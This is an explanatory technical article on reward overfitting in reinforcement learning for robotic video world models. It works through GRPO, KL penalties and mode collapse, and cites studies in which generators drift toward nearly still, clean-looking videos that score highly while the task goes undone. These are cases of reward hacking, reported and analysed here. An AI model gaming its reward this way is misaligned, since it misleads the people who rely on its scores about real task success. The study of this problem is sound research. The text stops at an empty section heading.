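# Reward overfitting in reinforcement learning for embodied video world models: why behaviour narrows and how to measure it

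## What is reward overfitting in a video world model?

Reward overfitting occurs when a generative model trained by reinforcement learning settles on a narrow range of outputs that score well. Reinforcement learning scores the model's outputs and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. With overfitting, the score keeps rising, but the outputs become less varied, less physically plausible or less successful at a task. In robotics, this problem matters for video world models, which predict as video what will happen when a robot acts or follows an instruction.

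In a hypothetical example, a video world model is asked to show a robot arm lifting a can from a table. Before any reinforcement learning, the model generates a different video each time. In some the gripper lifts the can, in others the can slips, and occasionally it melts into the robot's fingers. After many rounds of training against an automatic score, the model generates a sharp, steady, well-lit video in which the arm hovers and hardly anything moves. The video scores well because nothing in it looks wrong, even though the can is still on the table. *Reward as An Agent for Embodied World Models* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case, in which a general-purpose scorer gave 2.76 out of 5 for alignment to a nearly still video made for an instruction about gripping a sofa cushion.

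### What robots use these models for

A world model predicts how an agent's surroundings change as the agent acts on them. Roboticists traditionally used physics simulators for this. *Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026) explains that many now want an alternative because simulators have to simplify physical laws to keep the computation manageable, and they poorly model things that bend and fold, such as cloth. A video world model learns from recorded video instead. From a starting image and either an instruction in words or a sequence of robot actions, it generates the frames that should follow. "Embodied" means the model deals with a robot or some other body acting in a physical scene.

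Mei and colleagues describe four uses for video models in robotics. A video model can generate demonstrations for a robot's policy (the program that chooses the robot's movements) to imitate, so people don't have to record them by hand. It can simulate the real world and predict rewards while a policy learns by trial and error. It can test a finished policy, so a laboratory doesn't have to set up and staff real robot stations. It can also help with planning by generating possible futures, which software uses to choose a course of action.

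A policy can learn by reinforcement inside a fixed world model, but engineers can also train the world model itself by reinforcement, and that is when it can overfit its reward. They do this because video models still make objects vanish or deform in impossible ways and often fail to follow instructions. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) adds that longer videos are difficult because the model ordinarily trains by continuing only clean, real footage, while in use it continues from its own imperfect frames, so errors accumulate.

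### How noise becomes video

Most current video models are diffusion models or flow-matching models, two closely related designs. They usually work on a latent, a compressed array of numbers from which a decoder can rebuild the video. During training, engineers mix the latent of a real video with random noise, and a neural network learns to undo the damage. Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DanceGRPO*, a method for training image and video generators by reinforcement, write the flow-matching version as

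z_t = (1 − t)·x + t·ε

Here x is the clean latent, ε is Gaussian noise, and t runs from 0 (the clean video) to 1 (nothing but noise). The network learns to estimate the velocity u = ε − x, the direction that leads from the video to the noise. To generate a new video, the sampler draws pure noise at t = 1 and travels back against that direction, going from each noise level t to a slightly lower level s:

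z_s = z_t + u·(s − t)

If the estimate of u were exact, a single step would reach x. At high noise the estimate is far from exact, because the network averages over the many videos that could have produced the same noisy latent. The sampler therefore takes many small steps and re-estimates u at each one.

Each denoising step revises all the frames of the clip together, so a step does not correspond to a moment in the video. The steps revise the broad layout first and the fine detail later.

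Run like this, the procedure follows an ordinary differential equation (ODE), so the starting noise fully determines the video. Reinforcement learning needs more randomness than this. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the ODE with a stochastic differential equation (SDE) in image generators. The SDE sampler adds a little fresh noise at every denoising step and adjusts the direction of the step to compensate, so that the latents at each noise level have the same overall distribution as under the ODE. *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (2026) explains that randomness enters the ODE sampler only through the starting noise, while it also enters the SDE sampler along the whole path.

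This sampler noise makes videos differ even when they begin from the same starting noise. It also makes each denoising step a draw from a bell curve with a known centre and width, so we can calculate the step's probability. A deterministic step has no spread, so training would have no probability to raise or lower.

### A decision process with one reward

Reinforcement learning applies to decision processes, which consist of states, actions and rewards. Xue and colleagues treat denoising as a decision process. The state is the prompt, the current noise level and the current latent. The action is the move to the next, slightly cleaner latent. The reward is zero until the last step, when it is a scorer's rating of the finished video.

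The robot's own actions, such as moving its arm, are part of the prompt if the model receives them, and are not "actions" in this sense.

A single reward at the end gives coarse feedback. In their survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, Liu, He and Li (2026) point out that the standard method gives every denoising step equal credit for the final score, although early steps settle the overall structure and late steps refine details. If the video of the hovering arm scores well because it is sharp, the early steps that may have fixed the arm in place get as much credit as the late steps that made the video sharp.

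### Group relative policy optimisation

Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers first developed for language models. Each round starts with a prompt, which for a robot model might be a first frame and an instruction. The model generates several complete videos for that prompt, called rollouts, which together form a group. A scorer then gives each rollout a number, r_i. This number is called the proxy reward because it stands in for what the designers want, which nobody can write as a formula.

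Next, the algorithm compares every rollout with the others in its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

G is the size of the group, std is the standard deviation of its rewards, and A_i is the advantage of rollout i. Suppose the model generates these four videos from the prompt about the can.

| Rollout | Proxy reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm hovers; sharp, almost still | 0.80 | +0.25 | +1.39 |
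| Can rises; picture slightly blurred | 0.60 | +0.05 | +0.28 |
| Can rises; gripper deforms a little | 0.50 | −0.05 | −0.28 |
| Gripper knocks the can over | 0.30 | −0.25 | −1.39 |

The mean is 0.55 and the standard deviation about 0.18. The last part of the round is the update. The model's parameters shift so that the denoising steps behind videos with a positive advantage become more probable, and the steps behind the rest less so. For each step, let ρ be its probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated the video. Training then maximises the average of

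min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − δ, 1 + δ)·A)

where the clipping takes away the gain from moving far in one update. Li and colleagues set δ to 0.0001 and generate 16 videos for each of 16 prompts in every round, so learning proceeds in very many very small pushes.

The formula has no term for the can. In the table, the push toward the almost still video is five times as strong as the push toward the best real lift, and one of the two videos in which the can rises becomes less likely.

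The formula also discards the scale of the rewards. If the four scores had been 0.560, 0.552, 0.548 and 0.540, the advantages would have been the same. Tiny differences in score, which may be meaningless, can therefore affect training as much as large ones. If all four scores are equal, the group provides no training signal.

Implementations differ in ways that affect variety. Xue and colleagues start all the videos in a group from the same noise, because different starting noise led to reward hacking and unstable training in their video work. The videos in a group therefore differ only because of the sampler noise. Many set-ups also add a KL penalty to training. It grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's output distribution is from that of a reference model (the model before reinforcement learning, or a later snapshot of it). Xue and colleagues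 leave the penalty out by default because they saw little difference without it. Li and colleagues keep it and use a recent snapshot as the reference.

### Where the score comes from

Language models that write code can learn from a test that the code either passes or fails. Few robot videos can be judged by such a clear test, so engineers have tried several substitutes.

Some scorers learn from human judgements. VideoAlign rates a video's visual quality, motion quality and match with the text prompt. Xue and colleagues used it to train HunyuanVideo, a general text-to-video generator, but dropped the text-match score because it was unstable. The remaining reward had no separate term for whether the video showed what the prompt described. In *DreamTrue* (2026), which concerns a robot world model, people marked faults in the robot's body, the objects and the contact between them on videos from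 several world models. A vision-language model, which takes images and text together, then learned to predict these yes-or-no labels, and its predictions gave a continuous score.

A vision-language model can also judge videos from a prompt alone, with no special training. This is convenient but can go badly wrong. In *Wan-R1* (2026), a study of a general video generator that has to solve mazes on screen, the judge gave high marks to wrong solutions because it responded to smooth, purposeful-looking movement and did not check the path. Large judges are also slow and expensive to call for every rollout. *RoboAlign-R1* (2026) addresses this for robot models by distilling a multimodal judge, which means training a much smaller model to reproduce its judgements.

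A rule-based reward doesn't need a judge. For example, a program can check whether the marker in a maze reached the goal. But the choice of rule matters a lot. When *Wan-R1* rewarded only reaching the goal, the model learned to take long detours, because every successful route received the same reward. When only an exact match to the best path was rewarded, most videos scored zero and the model had almost no signal to learn from. A denser rule-based score worked better than either.

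Automatic checks of robot world models have usually compared the generated video with a real recording, for instance by perceptual similarity. *RoboAlign-R1* describes such checks as weak proxies for instruction following, physical plausibility and a correct outcome. Engineers can also use an inverse dynamics model to infer the robot's actions from the video, then have a program compare them with the actions in the prompt. The video can still be wrong when the actions match perfectly, since the arm can move exactly as commanded while a can passes through its fingers.

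### What the term means, and what it does not

Li and colleagues use the phrase "reward overfitting" while criticising earlier methods. They argue that most groups keep rollouts close to what the model already generates, because unfamiliar videos are the most likely to get undeserved high scores. In their view, this makes sampling almost deterministic, which leads to "a narrow set of reward-favored behaviors" and more reward overfitting. Reward overfitting can be defined without relying on this causal explanation. A video world model overfits its reward when it converges on a narrow set of videos that score highly on the proxy reward, while variety, plausibility or task success declines.

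Narrowing is any fall in the range of behaviours a model produces, whether or not quality also falls. Motion collapse is narrowing toward still or nearly still video as the proxy reward rises. A common sign of motion collapse is a drop in "dynamic degree", a metric in the video benchmark VBench that counts how many generated videos contain substantial motion, judged by how far the pixels move between frames.

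Reward overfitting cannot be detected from the reward, because the reward keeps rising while it happens. Detecting it requires a held-out evaluator, which is a metric, model or human judge that measures quality and plays no part in training.

Reward overfitting differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. The standard way to catch ordinary overfitting is to test the model on examples held back from training, but this test would miss the hovering arm. Li and colleagues give their models a first frame and an instruction from each recording and do not use the later frames as targets, so there is no correct video to memorise. The model has instead fitted the scorer too closely. If the prompt is new but the scorer is the same, a still video of a cup can score just as well as the still video of the can. The textbook *Reinforcement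 Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes a similar distinction, attributing overfitting to training data that is too narrow for the eventual test and over-optimisation to relying too much on an external signal.

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024), a paper on language models, uses "reward overfitting" in an older sense, to mean that a reward model's predictions on unseen human comparisons can get worse after a single pass through its training data. Such a reward model may be easier to exploit, but the problem comes from its own training and would exist even if no generator learned from it.

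Reward hacking is the broader idea. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave it its first formal definition, as the case where optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. Write J(π) for the average true reward of a model π and P(π) for its average proxy reward. A proxy is hackable, relative to some set of possible models, if the set contains two models π and π′ with

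P(π′) > P(π) and J(π′) < J(π)

If no such pair exists, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward, and the proxy is unhackable. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. So by this definition almost any useful scorer is hackable, even a good one.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking more precisely, relative to a reference policy. The proxy must correlate with the true reward over the reference policy's behaviour, as a car's average speed correlates with a shorter commute. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to less true reward than the reference policy had. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) writes the condition for a hackable proxy as J(π*) < J(π_ref), where J is a policy's true reward, π* is the policy that scores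 highest on the proxy, and π_ref is the reference policy. For a video model, this means that training leaves the model worse than it was before.

These definitions all compare averages over single outputs, which don't measure variety. Suppose one model lifts the can from the left half the time and from the right the other half, while another always lifts from the left. If every lift succeeds and success is the true reward, J is the same for both. A model can therefore narrow severely without satisfying any of these inequalities. A model could also satisfy them without narrowing, by exploiting its scorer's errors in many different ways. Reward overfitting and reward hacking therefore overlap, as in the case of the hovering arm, but neither contains the other.

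Reward over-optimisation develops over the course of training. Its best-known study is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), in which a language model learned from a proxy reward model while a separate, fixed "gold" reward model stood in for human judges. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises the result: the gold reward at first rose with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, then declined. The 2026 paper defines over-optimisation as the regime in which a higher proxy reward strictly means a lower true reward. This curve tracks only quality, so a model could improve by every measure of quality along the rising part while losing variety throughout.

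Preference mode collapse is the closest named problem to reward overfitting. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) coined the term in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* to describe image generators converging on a narrow range of high-scoring outputs, such as pictures that all share one glossy style or are all overexposed. They count it as a form of reward hacking and argue that earlier work tried to stop images from getting worse but overlooked that they were getting more alike. Much of their concern is that prompts for different faces, styles and layouts produce similar images.

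A robot model needs a different sort of variety. Li and colleagues stress that the motion should vary, since one scene can develop in several plausible ways while its fixed parts stay the same. The first frame already fixes the table, the can and the light, so a model that changed them would be making a mistake, and a measure that rewards new backgrounds would reward that mistake.

### Quality and variety

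Chen and colleagues analyse reward hacking in terms of quality and variety, which also distinguish the cases for video. Quality is what a held-out evaluator judges, including plausibility and task success. Variety is how much the events differ between videos generated from the same prompt. The proxy reward is separate from both, and it can rise whether each of them rises or falls.

If quality and variety both rise, so that the arm lifts the can more often and in more ways, training has done what its designers hoped. If both fall, as with the hovering arm, the model has clearly overfitted its reward.

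Quality can also fall while variety rises. Xue and colleagues found that too much sampler noise during training sometimes left an image generator producing noisy pictures, and a crude measure would count that noise as variety. This failure may involve reward hacking, but it is not overfitting, because the model has not converged on anything.

The remaining case, in which quality rises or holds steady while variety falls, is harder to classify. It occurred in the Flow-GRPO experiments on images. When Liu and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, quality fell on some tasks, but on another only variety fell. Whether that counts as overfitting depends on which kinds of output disappeared.

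Suppose that before training, ten videos of the can contain five failures, three lifts from above and two from the side. After training, all ten are lifts, six from above and four from the side. Total variety has fallen because the dropped cans and melted fingers are gone, which is the purpose of training. Suppose instead that all ten are lifts from above. The side lifts were just as good, and training removed them because the scorer rated lifts from above slightly higher, or because those lifts became more common by chance early in training. This is reward overfitting, though a milder case than the hovering arm. The relevant comparison is between the good videos before and after training, because a single figure for overall variety mixes the loss of failures with the loss of good alternatives.

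How much the milder case matters depends on what the model is used for. Planning software may need only one lift that works, but a robot trained on generated demonstrations that all approach from above will be unprepared for a can under a shelf.

When a model takes robot actions as input, the starting image and exact movements often leave little doubt about what should happen, so the videos in a group should agree. The variety to preserve is between different action sequences. *DreamTrue* trains on counterfactual actions, which differ from the recorded ones, and samples a separate group of videos for each. If the commanded movement misses the can, the correct video shows a miss. A model that has learned to show the can rising every time would score very well on a count of successful grasps, but it would be useless for testing a policy because every policy would pass. The rule that failures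 should become rarer therefore applies only to models instructed to succeed. Even for those models there is an exception, since Mei and colleagues note that engineers sometimes generate failures on purpose so that a robot can learn to recover from them.

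## Why does maximising a reward narrow what the model generates?

Even with a faultless scorer, maximising reward would make a model less varied, because average reward doesn't measure variety and is highest when the model generates only its highest-scoring video. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) makes this point about language models. Unrestrained maximisation turns the model into a degenerate distribution, with almost all the probability on very few outputs.

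The usual restraint is the KL penalty, and in the ideal case we can calculate exactly how much variety it saves.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

Let π_ref(x) be the probability that the reference model generates video x, R(x) the proxy reward of that video, and p any distribution over videos that training might produce. Training with a KL penalty tries to maximise

F(p) = Σ p(x)·R(x) − β·KL(p‖π_ref)

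The first term is the average reward. In the second, KL(p‖π_ref) = Σ p(x)·log(p(x)/π_ref(x)), and β sets how much this divergence costs. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof of which p maximises F. Both terms fit into one sum:

F(p) = −β·Σ p(x)·log[ p(x) / (π_ref(x)·exp(R(x)/β)) ]

The expression under p(x) is not a probability distribution, because it does not add up to 1. Dividing it by its total, Z, makes it one:

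p*(x) = π_ref(x)·exp(R(x)/β) / Z

With this definition the objective becomes

F(p) = β·log Z − β·KL(p‖p*)

Training cannot change β·log Z. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when p equals p*, so p* is the only optimum. It is the reference distribution "tilted" towards high rewards by an exponential factor. Z cancels when we compare two videos, a and b:

p*(a)/p*(b) = [π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)]·exp((R(a) − R(b))/β)

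Small differences in reward therefore become large differences in probability. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two outputs that the reference model generates equally often, with rewards 0.1 apart. At β = 0.001, which the paper describes as a common setting for language models, the output with the higher reward becomes more than 10^43 times as likely as the other.

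### Four ways to lift a can

A less extreme example has four kinds of lift, all successful, which the reference model generates equally often.

| Lift | Reward | Before training | Optimum at β = 0.1 | Optimum at β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From above | 0.80 | 25% | 47% | 92% |
| From the left | 0.75 | 25% | 29% | 7.5% |
| From the right | 0.70 | 25% | 17% | 0.6% |
| From behind | 0.60 | 25% | 6% | 0.004% |

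The exponential of the entropy, exp(−Σ p·log p), converts these shares into an effective number of behaviours. It is 4 when four behaviours are equally common and 1 when only one remains. Here it falls from 4 to about 3.3 at β = 0.1 and 1.4 at β = 0.02, while the average reward rises from 0.71 to 0.76 and then to 0.80. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.02 therefore raises the average reward by 0.04 and reduces the effective number of behaviours by more than half.

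The rewards in the table could be correct, since a lift from above may be a little steadier, but a difference in reward is still enough to cause narrowing. Narrowing is harmful only if the scorer is wrong and the favoured behaviour is actually worse, or if the model is used for something that requires the alternatives, such as producing demonstrations for a robot.

Only the size of the reward differences relative to β matters, so multiplying every reward by five has the same effect as dividing β by five. Repeatedly replacing the reference model can have that effect too. If each round of training started at β = 0.1, reached the optimum and used the result as the next reference, five rounds would give the results in the last column of the table.

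Real videos vary continuously. *When Do Gaussian Priors Fail?* (2026) works out the optimum for a reference model whose latents form several Gaussian clusters, with a reward that falls with the squared distance from a target. Every cluster shrinks and moves towards the target. How much it shrinks and moves depends on its variance, σ², and on τ², which is β divided by twice the weight on the reward. If σ² and τ² are equal, the cluster's centre moves halfway to the target and its variance halves. If τ² is a quarter of σ², the centre moves four fifths of the way and the variance falls to a fifth of its original value.

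These results are theorems about probability distributions, so they apply to videos as much as to sentences. However, they assume a model that can represent any distribution, training that reaches the optimum, and a penalty on the finished outputs. Video training rarely meets the last condition. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) explains that the usual penalty compares the velocities that the fine-tuned and original models predict during denoising. With suitable weights, this measures the divergence between whole denoising paths, which is an upper bound on the divergence between the finished outputs. The penalty can therefore penalise the model for reaching the same videos by a different path.

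### When variety survives

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that KL regularisation prevents collapse, because p* gives some probability to everything the reference model could generate. This is true, but that probability can be very small. In the last column of the table, the lift from behind would appear about once in 24,000 videos.

GX-Chen and colleagues draw almost the opposite conclusion. They argue that under common settings the objective's optimum is not diverse, so a model can lose variety even when training works perfectly. Their two cases are weak regularisation with unequal rewards, as in the table, and equal rewards. If two lifts score the same, the exponential factor is 1, so their ratio in p* is the same as in the reference model at every value of β. If the reference model generates lifts from above 20 times as often as lifts from the side, the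 optimal model does too.

Whether that second case counts as a loss depends on the comparison. GX-Chen and colleagues call a distribution multimodal only if every high-reward output is highly probable, so a reference model that was lopsided from the start does not qualify. But if we compare the good videos before and after training, their distribution has not narrowed. Dymetman's analysis of pass-or-fail rewards shows that as β approaches zero, p* approaches the reference model with its failures removed and the proportions among its successes unchanged. Without any penalty, however, a model that always repeats one success scores as well as one that preserves them all.

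So equal rewards for equally good behaviours are one condition under which the ideal optimum keeps its variety. Unequal rewards can also leave two behaviours equally common, if the reference model favours the lower-scoring one by the right amount. This happens at

β = (R(b) − R(a)) / (log π_ref(a) − log π_ref(b))

GX-Chen and colleagues simulated two behaviours with rewards of 0.75 and 1.0 and log-probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95. By the formula, the two should be equally likely at β = 0.25 / 1.90 ≈ 0.13, and the model's preference did switch between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. With many behaviours, a single value of β is unlikely to balance them all.

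Designers can also choose the reward to suit the distribution they want. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives an example in which the reward is higher for outputs that the reference model generates too rarely and lower for those it generates too often. The optimum then reproduces a two-cluster target exactly. GX-Chen and colleagues use a similar correction to make all outputs above a quality threshold equally likely. Their correction needs the probability of each finished output under the reference model. Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching* that language models provide this probability directly but diffusion models do not.

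Another option is to make each output's reward depend on what else the model generates. Passaro and colleagues do this by adding a term that depends on the whole distribution of outputs. In their experiments on image generators, this matched the best rewards of ordinary KL-penalised training with up to 29% more diversity.

Reversing the KL divergence helps less than its reputation suggests. The usual "reverse" penalty averages over what the trained model generates. A "forward" penalty, KL(π_ref‖p), averages over what the reference model generates, so it charges heavily for dropping anything. GX-Chen and colleagues show that its optimum is

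p(x) = β·π_ref(x) / (Λ − R(x))

where Λ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the four lifts at β = 0.02, this gives about 84%, 9%, 5% and 2%, an effective number of 1.8 compared with 1.4. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), which concerns language models, proves a general limit. If the best strategy leads every other by at least Δ in reward and had a share ν in the reference model, all the others together keep at most β·(1 − ν)/Δ. A forward penalty slows the narrowing, but one strategy still dominates once the reward gap is large enough compared with β.

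### When training misses the optimum

A neural network cannot represent every distribution, and the best one it can represent may be much narrower than p*. Dymetman illustrates this with five possible outputs, of which three are valid. The reference model gives the valid ones probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, which become 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36 once the failures are removed. Suppose the network can represent only two distributions. The first nearly matches those proportions but is valid only 93% of the time. The second is valid 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output. For any β below about 0.064, the second scores higher on the objective, because at low β a small gain in validity outweighs a large loss of variety. Video generators may face such a choice, though this is a conjecture. It seems plausible because no video network can remove every melted gripper without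 changing how often it generates each good lift.

The reverse KL penalty also increases very little when a model drops rare behaviours. If a model stops generating a lift that made up 5% of its videos and keeps everything else in proportion, KL(p‖π_ref) is only −log 0.95, or about 0.05. At β = 0.02, a gain of about 0.001 in average reward offsets this. The forward divergence, KL(π_ref‖p), would be infinite. *ARMOR* (2026) observed the same asymmetry in language models. A stronger penalty sharply reduced the reverse divergence, but the forward divergence fell much more slowly, a sign of dropped behaviours. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that output diversity kept declining without a penalty. Adding the penalty preserved some diversity when the original model was already capable, but lowered training accuracy.

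Sampling makes rare behaviours harder to recover because the algorithm can only reinforce a behaviour that appears in a group. With 16 videos in a group, a lift that the model generates 5% of the time is missing from 44% of groups, and one that it generates 1% of the time is missing from 85%. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of image generators, points out that the KL penalty has the same limitation. The penalty acts only on outputs that the current model samples, so it stops pulling the model back towards a type of output once the model no longer generates it. This follows from how the algorithm estimates its updates, so it holds for video too, though how much of the narrowing in video it explains is unknown. Starting all the videos in a group from the same noise, as Xue and colleagues do, could make the problem worse by limiting which behaviours the group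 can include.

Common behaviours, meanwhile, can pull ahead of equally good rare ones. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a model that chooses among fixed outcomes with softmax probabilities (a standard way of turning scores into probabilities) and learns by gradient ascent on average reward. Over training time s,

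d/ds log(p_i/p_j) = p_i·a_i − p_j·a_j

where a_i is the reward of outcome i minus the current average. Say that 40% of videos show a lift from above, 20% show a lift from the side and 40% fail. Each lift earns 1 and each failure 0, so the average is 0.6 and both lifts have an advantage of 0.4. The right-hand side is 0.16 − 0.08, which is positive, so the lift from above gains on the lift from the side although they are equally good.

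Sinha and colleagues' proof that this collapse is inevitable applies only when the objective is average reward alone. With a KL penalty added, the ideal optimum keeps the two lifts at their original ratio of two to one. The collapse also requires some videos to score worse than others, because all the advantages are zero when every video scores the same. In Sinha and colleagues' experiment on a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, GRPO put most of its probability on one region, even with an added incentive for randomness. Dividing each reward by how often its outcome occurred in the group restored all four regions. Applying this correction to video would require a rule for deciding which videos show the same outcome, because no two generated videos are identical.

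### How GRPO enlarges trivial differences

GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, which discards the scale of the rewards. For example, rewards of 0.70, 0.71, 0.70 and 0.69 have a standard deviation of about 0.007, so the advantages are 0, +1.41, 0 and −1.41.

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) blame reward hacking in image generators on "illusory advantage". Reward models often give almost identical scores to similar images made from one prompt. Normalisation then turns these negligible gaps into strong training signals, and training optimises the generator for them. In their experiments, training against the scorer HPSv2 produced oversaturated colours, and training against UnifiedReward produced unnaturally dark images while the score kept rising.

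The gradient contains the factor 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards in a group. The gaps between rewards shrink along with σ, so this factor does not by itself make the gradient larger for groups with similar rewards.

Trivial differences in reward can narrow the model when they come from a stable bias, which favours the same kind of video every time. Random scoring errors mostly cancel out because they favour different videos in different rounds. With raw rewards and β = 0.1, a bias of 0.01 would make the favoured video only about 10% more likely than an equally good rival. After division by 0.007, the same bias becomes 1.41, and the penalty hardly limits its effect.

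Wang and colleagues replace the scores with win rates. A judge compares every pair of images in the group, and each image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. With four images ranked from best to worst, the win rates are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The winner among four nearly identical images is therefore reinforced almost as strongly as before. Any improvement has to come from more reliable judgements, and Wang and colleagues argue that it is easier to pick the better of two similar images than to score each one accurately.

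*What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that normalisation also weakens the KL penalty as the model concentrates on one output, and that GRPO does not settle on the exponential tilt. The penalty weakens because dividing the rewards by σ has the same effect as multiplying β by σ. In the example of the four lifts, σ falls from 0.074 when all of them are equally common to 0.015 when the shares are 92%, 7.5%, 0.6% and almost nothing, so the same β gives a penalty about a fifth as strong. This result comes from GRPO's objective, so it applies to video models that combine group normalisation with a KL penalty.

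### One bias, every prompt

A stable bias in the reward model can also make videos from different prompts look alike. Chen and colleagues give an example from images, in which a prompt asked for minimalism but the generator produced an oily, over-rendered picture. The reward model scored it highly, but a human did not. When Chen and colleagues added "realistic" to the prompts of such glossy pictures, the scores fell, which suggests that the reward model had been rewarding gloss that the prompts had not asked for.

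Most of what a scorer rewards depends on the prompt, such as whether a video of a can shows a can. But if the scorer also gives glossier videos higher scores on every prompt, the updates that add gloss reinforce one another across the whole training set, because one network generates all the videos. Subtracting the group's average score does not remove this bias if some videos in the group are glossier than others. Chen and colleagues hypothesise that this is the main cause of collapse in image generators. For robot video it is a conjecture, although a scorer that always gives higher scores to steady cameras or plain backgrounds would have the same effect.

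### Why still video is a safe way to score

Motion gives a video generator many chances to make visible mistakes. A hand may deform as it moves, and a can may flicker or pass through a finger, while a nearly still video mostly has to preserve the first frame. A scorer that penalises defects but not missing action will therefore tend to give nearly still videos higher scores.

The best evidence for this narrowing comes from human judgements of general video generators. *DenseDPO* (Wu, Kag and colleagues, 2025) studied direct preference optimisation, which trains a generator on pairs of videos where people have marked the better one. The usual method generates the two videos from independent noise. Often one is clean but almost static, while the other has the requested motion but also distorted limbs or flicker. Annotators tended to choose the clean one, and training on their choices reduced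 the motion in the generator's videos.

Wu and colleagues then removed motion as a basis for choosing between videos. They made each pair by partly noising a real video and denoising it twice, so the two results moved alike but differed in local detail. Training on these pairs preserved the generator's motion. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the paired videos were also more alike in other ways, and training on them gave lower visual quality and a weaker match to the text than the usual method. Choi and colleagues report that automatic scorers can have the same bias. In their work on general video generators, rewards for human preference and visual quality could favour nearly static videos.

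However, a low risk of defects is not enough to explain a complete loss of motion. For example, a scorer might give 0.80 to any clean video and 0.50 to any video with a visible defect, without checking whether the can moves. Before training, half of the model's videos are still and half show a lift; 95% of the still videos and 50% of the lifts are clean. At β = 0.02, the ideal optimum removes practically all the defective videos and keeps the clean ones in their original proportions. The share of still videos rises from 50% to only about 66%, because a clean lift scores as well as a clean still video.

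The result is very different if the model can control how much motion a video contains but not whether a defect appears. The outcome then depends on average scores, which are 0.785 for still videos and 0.65 for lifts. At β = 0.02, this gap leaves about one lift for every 850 still videos. Real generators may be closer to this case. Wu and colleagues note that early denoising steps control the overall motion, whereas a clean result also depends on whether the network can draw a moving hand. If this explanation is right, motion collapse should be milder in generators that already render movement well. The same collapse would occur even in a model that could control defects if the scorer rated clean lifts slightly below clean still videos.

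Li and colleagues also found robot videos in which blur, shadows or occlusion hid physical faults, and others whose simplified backgrounds left less to get wrong. VideoAlign scored an example of the first kind 0.79 out of 1 for visual quality and an example of the second 0.80. Li and colleagues describe the nearly still videos as a way for the model to minimise risk. Their examples show that videos with these shortcuts can still score well, but it remains a conjecture that robot models adopt the shortcuts to avoid risk.

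## What happens to motion and variety when video generators are trained on learned rewards?

In several recent experiments, clips from general video generators lost most of their motion while the training reward kept rising. These generators make clips from text prompts or edit existing clips. None is a robot model, and a typical prompt describes a cat running on snow. The results still bear on robot models, because robotics researchers use similar generators, scorers and training methods.

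### One reward, three training methods

*GraftOOD* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2026) trained the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1, an openly available text-to-video generator, using a reward from HPSv3, a model that predicts how much people will like an image. HPSv3 scores one frame at a time, so it has no direct information about movement. The reward was the average score of the best 30% of frames.

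They repeated the experiment with three training methods. Flash-GRPO, a version of GRPO, updates the model at only one denoising step for each group. DiffusionNFT and FlowAWR add fresh noise to the finished videos and adjust the network's velocity estimates towards the videos that scored well and away from those that scored badly. Neither method needs the probabilities of denoising steps.

| Training method | HPSv3 (the reward) | Dynamic degree | VideoAlign motion quality |
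|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.70 | 48.61 | −0.34 |
| Flash-GRPO | 5.11 | 28.67 | −0.43 |
| DiffusionNFT | 7.23 | 14.24 | 0.21 |
| FlowAWR | 8.10 | 4.86 | 0.47 |

Motion fell with every method, and it fell most where the reward rose most. After FlowAWR, only about one video in twenty contained substantial motion. But even a small gain in reward can come with a large loss of motion. Flash-GRPO raised the reward by just 0.41, yet dynamic degree dropped by 20 points. FlowAWR raised the reward about eight times as much and reduced dynamic degree by a little over twice as much. The table does not show which method best preserves motion for the same gain in reward, because FlowAWR may have optimised the same reward further.

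The nearly still videos also scored higher on two models that were not used in this training. After FlowAWR, the score from VisionReward, another model of human preferences, rose from 1.26 to 5.11, and VideoAlign's motion-quality score also rose. VideoAlign's text-alignment score barely changed, so by that measure the videos matched their prompts about as well as before. In a separate run, Fu and colleagues used VideoAlign's motion-quality score as the reward. That score rose but dynamic degree fell again, so rewarding motion quality does not necessarily preserve the amount of motion.

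### One training method, different rewards

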